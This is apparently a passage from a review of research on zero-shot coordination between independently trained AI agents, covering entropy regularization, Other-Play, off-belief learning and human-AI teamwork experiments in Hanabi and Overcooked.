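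### Training that leaves the tie unbroken

Designers can reduce the problem with a setting that most training programs already have. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, studied a bonus that encourages agents to keep their choices varied. If an agent takes action *a* with probability p(a), the entropy of its choice is

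−Σ p(a) log p(a)

The entropy bonus is zero if the agent always does the same thing and highest if all its actions are equally likely. A number called the entropy coefficient determines how much the bonus counts relative to the reward. Designers usually keep it small, just large enough to make agents explore.

Forkel and colleagues explain the effect of a larger coefficient with this game, in which both players receive the number shown:

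| | Second player plays X | Second player plays Y | Second player plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player plays X** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **First player plays Y** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **First player plays Z** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The joint plans X-X and Y-Y tie for best. Ordinary training leads some pairs of agents to play X and others to play Y. When agents from different pairs play together (cross-play), their average score across many pairs is 0. An agent that always played Z would score 1 with any partner.

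Now suppose a large entropy bonus keeps each player about as likely to play X as Y, with probability *q* for each. Against such a partner, X has an expected payoff of 2q − 2q + (1 − 2q), or 1 − 2q, and so does Y. Z has a payoff of 1, which is better whenever *q* is above zero. The players come to prefer Z, though the bonus keeps them from playing it every time. After training, the designer removes the randomness by having each agent always take its most probable action, and every pair then plays Z.

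With a small bonus, when one player leans slightly towards X, X becomes more valuable to the other, and the lean grows as it does in the lever game. In Forkel and colleagues' experiment, the players switched from X or Y to Z at an entropy coefficient between 1.0 and 1.2.

Forkel and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists for every task that fits the Dec-POMDP model. Above it, training reaches the same joint policy from any starting point, and that policy respects the task's symmetries, meaning that it treats two options alike if swapping them would leave the task unchanged. The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for every situation, and it assumes that learning is perfectly smooth. An earlier version also covered learning in noisy steps, but they withdrew that part after finding a mistake in it. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, so researchers have to test experimentally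 whether the result holds for them.

It carries over remarkably well in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues used an entropy coefficient of 0.01 for the low setting and 0.05 for the high one, or 0.08 with five players:

| Players | Self-play, low entropy | Cross-play, low entropy | Self-play, high entropy | Cross-play, high entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| **3** | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
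| **4** | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| **5** | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low-entropy scores fall as the number of players rises, partly because every player in a cross-play game comes from a different run, so a team of four may use four different codes. With five players, a gap of about two points remains even at high entropy, but a different network design reduced it to 0.14 points.

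In the two-player game, high entropy lowered the self-play score by only 0.03 points. The private codes therefore added almost nothing to the scores of the agents that used them. Hanabi has joint plans that score nearly as well without any arbitrary choices. Specialised methods had already found such plans, reaching 24.30 in two-player cross-play, but standard training with low entropy had missed them. However, these results are for partners trained in much the same way. Agents with different entropy coefficients worked well together only if both coefficients were high and fairly close.

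Some tasks require agents to commit to a plan more firmly than high-entropy training allows. In another of Forkel and colleagues' examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can either send Bob an arbitrary signal at no loss or give up points to show him the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, and either player can opt out for 1 point. If Alice gives up 3 points to show the animal, they earn 7 without needing an arbitrary code, and high-entropy training finds this plan. If she has to give up 8, the same plan earns 2, which is still better than opting out. But high-entropy training leads Alice to opt out, because Bob acts too randomly during training for her to give up 8 points and count on a correct guess. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap only by raising entropy so far that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

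### Drivers that agree without having met

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, found almost no gap in a more practical task. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a policy that imitates human drivers in one city, such as Boston, and adapts it to another, such as Singapore, by self-play on a simulated map. The policy is penalized for straying too far from the original human-like driving.

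Wang and colleagues trained five sets of drivers separately and tested every pairing. At the training stage with the highest success rate in Singapore, cars reached their goals 94.3 per cent of the time in both self-play and cross-play. Across all 19 training stages compared, the two rates never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues credit the human-like starting policy and the penalty, which keep separate runs close to the same style of driving. This is plausible, since drivers who start with the same habits have fewer ties to break. The map also determines which side of the road to use, the most obvious tie in driving. But the test may not have required much coordination. The scenes lasted nine seconds, and the typical one began with three vehicles, with about 27 metres between a vehicle and its nearest neighbour.

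In another test, one trained car drove among cars that replayed recorded human journeys, and its success rate fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to lost conventions, such as merging in the expectation that another car will make room. But the replayed cars couldn't respond to the trained car, so its success rate may have fallen for that reason rather than because the conventions were unfamiliar.

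### Which tasks make conventions diverge

Separate runs are most likely to develop conflicting conventions when several joint plans are about equally good, parts of different plans work badly together, and nothing in the task or the agents' earlier training favours one plan. Hidden information often creates these conditions. Gessler and colleagues note that if both agents can see everything, each can work out the best joint plans from the current situation and do its part of one. They fail only if their chosen plans clash immediately, as in the lever game. If one agent knows something the other needs, it has to convey that information, and any action that barely lowers the score can become a signal with an arbitrary meaning.

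Agents have fewer equally good conventions to choose from when doing the task itself reveals the information their partners need. In the OvercookedV2 layout that Benintendi and colleagues used, a cook reveals part of the recipe by putting an ingredient in the pot. When Gessler and colleagues trained agents from extra starting situations in that layout, the cross-play score rose from 36 to 112, compared with a self-play score of 170. The same training never raised cross-play above zero in the layout where pressing the button loses points and agents had signalled with ingredients on the counter.

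An agent's memory also affects which strategies it learns. *The Hanabi Challenge* describes a second type of agent that remembered only the last action. Agents of this type trained in separate runs learned very similar strategies, mostly using number hints to show that the newest card was playable. Their developers suggest that the short memory left fewer strategies to choose from. These agents also scored lower in two-player self-play, about 20.6 against 22.7 for the type with a longer memory, but they also had much less training.

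In the hardest case, no good plan remains once agents stop making arbitrary choices. Benintendi and colleagues built a game in which two agents must privately choose the same one of five cards, all worth the same. Agents given standard training scored perfectly in self-play but matched only at chance in cross-play. High entropy didn't raise cross-play above chance at any setting they tried. Other-Play didn't either, because no card stands out the way the tenth lever does.

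The agents did much better when they could break the tie after they met. Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see, during seven steps before the choice, which cards its partner's neural network was attending to, and trained the agents to focus on the same card. Agents from separate runs then matched 82 per cent of the time. This method could be used with a real stranger only if both designers made their agents' attention visible in a form the other agent could read.

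## Agreeing on a training method instead of a plan

Once two agents have settled on different levers, neither can fix the mismatch with a single pull. Their designers could have prevented it by agreeing on how to train the agents, without discussing levers. Hu and colleagues ask which learning method independent designers should adopt if their agents must work together on tasks nobody can foresee.

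This is the team reasoner's question, asked by designers instead of agents. The designers are the group, their options are learning methods, and the best method is the one that does best when everybody uses it. Hu and colleagues write about equilibria, not team reasoning, so the comparison is an interpretation.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, relies on the symmetries of a task. A symmetry is a way of relabelling states, actions and observations that leaves the probabilities and rewards unchanged. For example, if a robot has to reach the middle of a room, the mirror image of the room with "left" and "right" swapped is the same task. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine levers worth 1 is a symmetry, but no symmetry moves the tenth lever, because it is the only one worth 0.9.

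Write φ for a symmetry and φ(π₂) for the second player's policy after relabelling. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises the average over all symmetries, each equally likely:

J_OP(π) = E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

In effect, each agent prepares for a partner that has learned the same kind of strategy but may have made every arbitrary choice differently.

If a policy always pulls lever four, relabelling sends the partner to any of the nine levers with equal probability, so the policy earns 1/9, or about 0.11. If it always pulls the tenth lever, relabelling changes nothing and it earns 0.9. Mixing the two doesn't help, because if both players pull the tenth lever with probability *t*, they earn 0.9*t*² + (1 − *t*)²/9 on average, which is highest when *t* is 1.

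Hu and colleagues argue that both designers using Other-Play is the best equilibrium available, but it isn't the only one. Suppose two designers each choose between Other-Play and ordinary self-play for the lever game. Their agents earn 0.9 if both choose Other-Play and about 0.11 if both choose self-play. If the designers choose differently, the agents earn nothing, because only the Other-Play agent pulls the tenth lever. The choice of method is therefore a Hi-Lo game. A designer who reasons by best response can conclude only that Other-Play is right if the probability that the other designer uses it is above about 11 per cent.

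Other-Play is easy to add to an existing training program. In each practice game, the program gives each agent its own random relabelling. In Hanabi the symmetries are the 120 orderings of the colours, so one agent may see blue cards where its partner sees red ones, and "blue" can't come to mean "discard your fourth card". This raised the average cross-play score of one type of agent from 2.52 to 15.32 and hardly changed its self-play score. For another type, which also had to predict whether each of its cards was playable as a side task, Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 17.65 to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

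However, Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on labels. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works however the colours are reshuffled.

Designers also have to supply the symmetries, which are computationally hard to find in general. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, do without symmetries by training a series of agents at the same time, each learning to respond to the agent one level below. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps the idea of Other-Play but learns the symmetries, including some that are not just relabellings.

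### A tie that Other-Play cannot break

Hu and colleagues' argument assumes that only one strategy, apart from relabelled versions of it, maximises the Other-Play objective. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proves that several strategies can maximise it and that these can be incompatible with each other.

The *label-free coordination game* defines what it means for designers to have no labels in common. Every designer receives the same task, but with different random labels. Each designer uses a learning algorithm to train a whole team, then keeps the agent for one position and discards the rest. The agents they kept play together, and every designer receives the team's reward. The *label-free coordination problem* is to find the one algorithm that an adviser should recommend to all the designers.

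Other-Play fails to solve this problem in a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled. Nothing distinguishes the levers at the start, so both players choose at random. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

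Two players who both follow the "repeat" strategy earn 0.5 on average. Half the time they match twice and gain 2, and the other half they miss in the first round, lose 1, and then break even on average in the second. Two players who both follow "switch" also earn 0.5. But a player who repeats and a partner who switches earn −0.5 on average, because they always miss in the second round after matching in the first. Other-Play doesn't favor either strategy, since relabelling the levers leaves both unchanged. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, some training runs learned "repeat" and others learned "switch".

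Treutlein and colleagues propose that the designers also adopt a common tie-breaking function, which gives every strategy a score that doesn't depend on labels. Each designer trains several teams with Other-Play and keeps the one with the highest score. The function they built is a neural network with random weights, which all the designers generate from the same random seed, so the scores are arbitrary but the same for everyone. Other-Play with tie-breaking provably solves the label-free problem, and when designers had up to 32 teams to choose from, agents from separate runs earned close to the maximum reward.

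Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless find this unsatisfactory, because zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary agreements. Designers who have never spoken have no more reason to pick the same random seed than the same lever. A bias they already share might be more acceptable, such as a preference for simplicity, which could favour "repeat" over "switch".

Sometimes no tie-breaking function would help. In another of their games, one player has an extra task in the last round. This lets Other-Play tell the players apart, so it learns plans in which one player switches levers after a mismatch and the other stays. Such a plan earns more than choosing at random, but nothing about the game suggests which player should switch. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both to randomise, yet tie-breaking can't select that plan because Other-Play never learns it.

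They therefore propose a stricter problem, in which designers may share the general idea of a method but not code, parameters or seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague, and they don't define the new problem formally.

Wolski and colleagues came close to testing it in their Yokai experiment, where agents did almost as well with partners from a different implementation of Other-Play as with partners from the same one. They made 22 implementations, which also differed in network type and initial weights, and trained eight policies with each. They kept only eleven of the implementations, because agents from the others scored below 5 even with their own training partners.

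So these details made little difference once an implementation worked well enough, but half of the 22 implementations didn't. One research team made all 22, using the same underlying learning algorithm. Separate companies working from a written description might differ in ways that the team didn't think to vary.

### Reading past actions literally

Another way to rule out arbitrary conventions is to change how agents interpret their partners' actions. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) give the example of a Hanabi player who is told that a card is green. That is true whoever gives the hint. But if the players name a colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play it". In self-play, extra meanings like this develop, as the private meaning of "blue" did, because agents choose hints based on how their partners interpret them, and interpret hints based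 on when their partners give them.

Off-belief learning avoids this circularity by fixing how agents interpret past actions. A level 1 agent chooses the action that would be best if a random player had taken all past actions and level 1 agents would take all future ones. A random player's choices reveal nothing about what it knows, so the agent relies only on facts that the game guarantees. It still gives useful hints because it expects its partner to make good use of those facts later.

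Let τ be everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let Q(*a* | τ) be the average future reward of action *a* under these two assumptions. The agent takes action *a* with probability

π₁(*a* | τ) = exp( Q(*a* | τ) / T ) / Σ exp( Q(*a′* | τ) / T )

The sum is over all available actions. The lower the temperature T, the more reliably the agent takes the best action. Hu and colleagues prove that for any T above zero there is exactly one such policy. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last move, the assumption about the past determines what each action is worth. At the move before that, an action's worth depends only on the same assumption and on how the last player will act, which is already determined. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move. In principle, designers who choose the same temperature will all end up with the same agent without needing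 a list of symmetries.

Hu and colleagues tested this in a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice can give up 5 points to show Bob the animal. At level 1, Bob treats the light as random and learns nothing from it, so Alice shows him the animal and every pair earns 5 points. Agents trained by self-play signal with the light instead, and with strangers they gain 10 or lose 10 about equally often. An agent trained as a best response to a random partner opts out for only 1 point when it plays Alice, because it expects Bob to guess at random even after seeing the animal.

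The uniqueness proof requires players to move one at a time. If they move simultaneously, the designers can put them in an artificial order, in which the later player can't see the earlier one's choice and assumes it was random. In Hakli's brick game, if the human comes first and the temperature is low, the robot assumes the human chose at random, so it waits. The human expects this and takes the brick, and they get 4. If the robot comes first, the human waits and the robot takes the brick, and they get only 3. The designers would therefore have to agree on the order too.

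In the lever game, neither order works well. The later player slightly prefers the nine levers to the tenth, as an agent does at the start of self-play, so it picks one of the nine at random and the pair earns about 0.11 on average.

Level 1 also rules out conventions that agents may need. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) points out that off-belief learning prevents costless signals, which are the key to success in the paper's hint-and-guess game.

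Higher levels bring some conventions back. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it. A level 3 agent interprets past actions as if a level 2 agent had taken them, and so on.

In two-player Hanabi, level 1 agents scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, so players can earn nearly 21 of the 25 points by taking hints at face value. Level 4 agents scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play. Other-Play with the same network design scored 24.14 in self-play but only 21.77 in cross-play. The high-entropy training later studied by Forkel and colleagues scored 24.45 in cross-play, slightly higher than the level 4 agents.

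### What experienced players read into a hint

Experienced human Hanabi players infer much more from a hint than its literal content. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) presents a way to detect this in game records. Each time someone plays a card, a program considers every hand consistent with the hints and the visible cards, and calculates the probability that the play will fail. The *convention gap* is the average of these probabilities minus the proportion of plays that actually failed.

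In Fukushima and colleagues' worked example, a player knows that a card is red or blue and that its number is between 2 and 5. The next cards needed are the red 2 and the blue 4. After the program excludes every visible card, eight cards fit the hints and three are playable (one red 2 and two blue 4s), so the predicted probability of failure is 5/8. If players in such positions nearly always succeed, their partners' choices must have conveyed more than colours and numbers. Fukushima and colleagues prove that if those choices conveyed nothing more, the gap between predicted and actual failure rates would approach zero over many games, provided that the shuffle is fair and players use only information from the game.

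Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, used the measure to compare off-belief agents with people:

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1 agents** | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| **Level 5 agents** | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| **Human pairs** | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

Three quarters of the level 5 gap comes from one situation, where the partner has just named a card's colour and the player immediately plays it. If the hint conveyed only the colour, 41.1 per cent of these plays should fail, but only 0.8 per cent do. The agents have in effect learned that a colour hint means "play this card". Humans have nearly the same gap in this situation, at 40.9 points compared with 40.3 for the agents.

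Humans differ most from the agents in their use of indirect hints, where a player hints about one card to get the partner to play another. When people played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint about a different card, the predicted failure rate was 69.6 per cent, but the actual rate was 5.7 per cent. This fits a convention called the finesse, which the players' online community teaches. Agents trained with off-belief learning didn't learn to use such hints at any level. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that they may be unable to, because an agent at each level can infer from a hint only what an agent at the level below would have conveyed with it. Adding levels doesn't seem to solve this.

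A positive gap does not prove that players have a convention, since a partner who tends to point out playable cards also produces a positive gap. A larger gap also does not mean better play, since Level 5 agents averaged 24.16 points and the human pairs 18.52. The human games came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players might have a much smaller gap.

Still, the results suggest a conflict between cooperating with unfamiliar artificial agents and cooperating with people. Artificial agents can cooperate with each other by inferring as little as possible from each other's choices, but an experienced human expects a partner to infer much more from those choices and to mean much more by its own. In *Off-Belief Learning*, level 4 agents averaged 23.76 with each other and 16.76 with a program trained to imitate human players, though Other-Play agents averaged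 only 8.55 with that program.

Fukushima and colleagues found a similar problem in records of people playing with three hand-written programs. One gives informative hints without considering what the human is likely to do next, while the other two choose hints to prompt the action they want the human to take. People took about the same literal risk with all three, playing cards with an average predicted failure rate of 38 to 41 per cent. But 34.4 per cent of their plays failed with the first program, compared with 14.4 and 17.6 per cent with the others. The difference also appeared among people who had played with both kinds of program, so it wasn't just due to better players getting better partners.

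### Partners trained by another method

The same difficulty arises between artificial agents if their designers choose different methods. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) observes that researchers have come to focus on agents that coordinate with others trained by the same algorithm, without requiring them to play well with anyone else. A method that is best when everyone adopts it may be a poor choice for a designer who expects other kinds of partner. Treutlein and colleagues note that in the lever game, the best response to a varied population of self-play agents is to pull one of the nine levers at random. This earns only 0.11, but the tenth lever would earn nothing.

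*Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) measured the effect in Hanabi by having every pair of 128 agents, trained by nine methods, play 2,500 games. The table gives average scores for four of the methods. The first three include a side task of predicting which cards are playable. The last column gives scores with partners from three self-play methods that do nothing to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners.

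| Training method | Partners from the same method | Partners from other methods | Partners from the three self-play methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| **Other-Play** | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| **Any-Play** | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| **Off-belief learning** | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

Of the methods compared, off-belief learning has the highest score when its agents are paired with each other and the lowest when they are paired with agents trained by other methods. Its training runs all end in nearly the same policy, so its agents coordinate almost perfectly with each other, but nothing makes that policy suitable for other partners. Other-Play raised the score between agents trained by the same method by more than four points but did not change their score with agents trained by other methods. It helped more when agents did not have the side task, raising their score with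 agents trained by other methods from 7.3 to 12.2.

Any-Play, Lucas and Allen's own method, prepares an agent for partners who play in different ways. At the start of each practice game, one of two agents receives a random number, and the pair earns a bonus if the other agent works out the number from how its partner plays. The first agent therefore develops many recognisable styles, and the second learns to cooperate with all of them. After training, the designer uses only the second agent. Any-Play scored best with other kinds of partner, but its average of 14.2 was far below what most of these agents achieved with partners trained the same way.

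Lucas and Allen warn that such averages depend on which partners the tester chooses. Most of their agents descended from the same few self-play programs, and only five of the 128 used off-belief learning. The ranking can reverse with other partners. Hu and colleagues paired their agents with a partner they had rewarded early in training for giving colour hints. Level 4 of off-belief learning averaged 21.78 with this partner, while Other-Play averaged 4.05.

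## Assuming that the partner will play its part perfectly

Two partners can agree on the best joint plan and still do badly because one of them keeps making mistakes. Most of the methods in the previous section guard instead against a partner that follows a different plan. Other-Play and off-belief learning still assume that partner will play competently.

Suppose an agent can either rely on its partner or act alone. Relying earns the pair 10 if the partner does its part and nothing if it fails. Acting alone earns 6 whatever the partner does. No two plans tie for best, and both partners want the 10. If the partner fails with probability *e*, relying earns 10(1 − *e*) on average, which is less than 6 when *e* is above 0.4.

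In self-play, the agent learns to rely on its partner because the partner is a copy of itself that almost never fails by the end of training. It then earns 5 with a partner that fails half the time and 2 with one that fails 80 per cent of the time. It could have earned 6 in either case by acting alone.

Self-play makes the same assumption in competitive games, where it does little harm because an opponent's mistakes only help the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects 8, but the human's mistake leaves both players with 1, the worst possible result.

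### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues also built the simplified version of the video game Overcooked that most later studies use. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns the pair 20 points. The five kitchen layouts include Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a soup alone, and Counter Circuit, where a cook can carry onions around a counter to the pots or pass them across it.

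For each layout, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people. They divided the games into two halves and trained one program on each half to imitate the players. The first program served as a training partner, and the second stood in for an unfamiliar human in the tests. They compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a small group, and agents that started in self-play but finished training with the first program.

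The self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves, but they struggled to match the score of a plain imitation program when paired with the human stand-in. The stand-in's weaknesses don't fully explain this, because an agent trained with that stand-in scored much higher with it.

Sixty people then played all five layouts, each with one type of agent. The agents trained with a human model scored highest in three layouts and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Overall they did significantly better than the self-play agents (p = 0.01). That comparison leaves out games in which people ignored the task and got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

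Expecting perfect partners caused only some of the self-play agents' trouble. Some came from clashing conventions, as when the agents expected everyone to walk round a ring-shaped kitchen in the same direction and kept colliding with people who didn't. Gessler and colleagues later showed that much of the problem in Overcooked also comes from agents' inexperience with unusual situations.

A planning program in the same study shows the assumption of perfect execution more clearly. It worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took the first step of its own part, saw what its partner did and then planned again. This is close to the explicit team reasoning that Hakli proposed for robots. The planner did better with a copy of itself than the self-play agents did with copies of themselves, but its score fell drastically with the human stand-in. Carroll and colleagues attribute much of the drop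 to speed, because the program planned for a partner that moved optimally and human-like play is much slower. Planning again after every step didn't solve this, since each new plan was based on the same assumption.

### Practising with weaker partners

The obvious remedy is to let the agent practise with partners that make mistakes. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. The method first trains 32 agents separately by self-play and saves three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. It then trains a new agent with all 96 as partners. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

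The separate training runs supply different conventions, and the saved versions supply different levels of skill. To find out which matters more, Strouse and colleagues also trained agents with only the 32 fully trained partners. In a further version, those partners had different kinds of neural network as well. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game:

| Partner in the test | All 96 partners | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained, with varied networks |
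|---|---|---|---|
| **Imitation of human players** | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| **Varied self-play agents** | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| **Untrained agents** | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The agents in the middle column had practised with partners from 32 separate runs but never with an unskilled one, and they delivered less than half as many soups with the human imitation. Practising with a variety of conventions was not enough. Some of the benefit of weak partners may come from the unusual situations they create, because the experiment doesn't separate the effect of those situations from that of the partners' lack of skill.

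The result held with people in a study of 114 participants. People paired with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than those paired with any other kind of agent, including one trained with a human model, and they preferred it as a partner. People stand still much of the time, which a self-play agent rarely sees in training, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent had learned to move around them. It also used the two cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents mostly used one.

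The method needs no human data, and the weaker partners take no extra work because training produces them anyway. The difficulty is training a large enough pool, and Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large one. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tries to make a pool more useful by deliberately giving its partners different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, its agent was the only one to score higher with people than an expert human partner did, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045).

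### Thinking in tasks instead of movements

An agent may rely on its partner in small ways that its designer never notices. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that waits to put an onion in the pot until its partner stands in a specific spot, facing a specific way. This may work perfectly with the agent's training partner, but a stranger may never stand in that spot.

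They think people avoid such habits because they coordinate in terms of tasks, such as "put an onion in the pot", instead of individual movements. They therefore built an agent with two parts. A manager picks the next task from a list of 12, and a worker carries it out. The worker is rewarded for completing the task whatever the partner does, so it has no reason to wait for a particular pose. The manager learns from the team's score, but it can't control individual movements.

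This structure raised scores with unfamiliar artificial partners by 18.0 per cent for agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play and by 47.9 per cent for agents trained with a human model. Both kinds of agent also scored significantly higher with people. The structured Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 165 points with people, and participants preferred them to the unstructured version in 65 per cent of comparisons. The structure requires extra engineering, since designers have to write the list of tasks and build a separate training environment for each part.

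Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also found a case where practising with weak partners hurts performance. In Forced Coordination, where a cook needs its partner for every soup, agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored lower than agents trained with a human model. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suggest that this is because a third of the partners in the pool are untrained. The agent can't earn anything with them, so it effectively loses a third of its training. In terms of the earlier example, this kitchen has no safe action. The agent can earn something only by relying on its partner, so there is no point in learning when not to.

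### When people dislike a partner that scores well

The score doesn't always show which partner people prefer. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. One, an Other-Play agent, held the best published score with unfamiliar artificial partners. The other, SmartBot, followed hand-written rules and was not designed to play with strangers.

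Siu and colleagues expected the Other-Play agent to score higher than SmartBot and to be more popular. They found no significant difference in score (p = 0.709), though a study of this size could have missed a modest one. Participants clearly preferred SmartBot on almost every measure. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that participants found the Other-Play agent unpredictable and untrustworthy, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well. Their ratings of how well the team was playing correlated only weakly with the score (about 0.28).

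The preference may have had more to do with conventions than with mistakes. Many of the participants considered themselves experienced players, and SmartBot uses common human conventions, according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025). That study tested more agents with 241 people and found that the final score predicted people's preferences less well than measures such as how varied the agent's actions were and how well it cooperated with other artificial agents.

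Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found a similar mismatch between scores and preferences in Overcooked. Agents trained with a human model generally scored lower than agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, but people rated them higher on every question. Because different groups rated the two kinds of agent, this is only a hint that human data makes an agent more pleasant to work with.

### What human data is worth

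Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, set up a standard test in Hanabi that makes it possible to put a rough value on human data. They trained stand-ins for human players on more than 100,000 two-player games from a website for Hanabi enthusiasts. Other researchers can test their agents with these stand-ins but can't download them, and they get only a small sample of the human games to train on. The first results for the two-player game were:

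| Training method | Human games available | Average score (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| **Best response to a human model, all data** | 101,096 | 22.59 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | None | 21.04 |
| **Best response to a human model, small sample** | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| **Fictitious Co-Play** | None | 14.01 |
| **Other-Play** | None | 13.91 |
| **Self-play** | None | 10.16 |
| **Imitation alone, small sample** | 1,858 | 2.12 |

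With a small sample of human games, training against a human model did worse than off-belief learning, which uses no human games. With about 54 times as many games, training against a human model gained three points and ranked first. In the three-player game, the larger data set raised its score from 11.89 to 18.80. Human data is evidently valuable, but few tasks have 100,000 recorded games.

Fictitious Co-Play did much worse here than in Overcooked, although its agent practised with 144 partners. Weak partners can teach an agent to expect mistakes, but not how to interpret a human's hints. Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025. It averaged 9.91 when its prompt included a description of the human conventions. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this score is a poor guide to what language models can do now.

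The challenge's stand-ins make few mistakes, so it tests agents more on conventions than on coping with mistakes. When the two-player stand-ins play with copies of themselves, they average more than 22.5 points and lose all their lives in at most one game in a thousand. The human pairs that Fukushima and Puphal studied, from the same website, averaged about four points less. Dizdarević and colleagues say the real test of their stand-ins will be having people play with them.

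An agent that does well with skilled players may not suit beginners, and vice versa. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) found that its Hanabi agents tended to work better with less experienced players, while experts did best with other experts. The number of games in each group was small.

### Relying on the partner too little

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and act alone when its partner is ready to help. This mistake may not show in the score. In Counter Circuit, for example, the pair still earns points when one cook makes soup and the other stands idle.

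*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much the players depend on each other. It looks for pairs of actions in which one player makes the other's later action possible, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. A pair counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the players didn't just hand it back and forth.

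They tested Fictitious Co-Play and three later methods that also train an agent with a pool of varied partners. Thirty-six students played with the agents in Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, and in Forced Coordination, where it is necessary. The table shows how often the agents failed to take up a person's opening, such as an onion left on the counter:

| Agent | Not taken up in Counter Circuit | Not taken up in Forced Coordination |
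|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious Co-Play** | 98% | 37% |
| **MEP** | 82% | 40% |
| **HSP** | 81% | 41% |
| **COLE** | 70% | 38% |

The figures for Counter Circuit probably overstate the problem, since a person may put an onion down for reasons other than passing it. But when the Fictitious Co-Play and HSP agents were paired with a scripted partner that had a fixed plan of passing onions across the counter, they never picked one up, and those pairs scored nothing.

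In the Overcooked layout Forced Coordination, pairs that depended on each other more also scored higher (a correlation of 0.81), but in the Counter Circuit layout the correlation was only 0.19. This makes it hard to tell from scores alone whether an agent has learned to cooperate or just to work efficiently near someone else.

One possible interpretation is that practice with hopeless partners taught these agents to act alone. Biswas and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that agents rarely try cooperative strategies in training when they can earn the same reward without them. Both could be true.

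To remedy this, they added a bonus for constructive dependence to the training reward. The agents then depended more on their partners, and task scores stayed about the same. These results come from training and don't show how such agents would treat a new human partner. The bonus could also bring back the original error. If the agent in the first example got 2 extra points whenever relying succeeded, it would rely on partners that fail up to half the time. With a partner that fails 45 per cent of the time, the pair would then earn 5.5 on average instead of 6.

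### Planning around a known error rate

A defender of team reasoning could reply that the reasoning itself is not at fault. A joint plan's value to the group depends on how reliably the members can carry it out. If both members know that one of them fails half the time, they should conclude that the other member should act alone. On this view, the self-play agent went wrong by treating *e* as zero.

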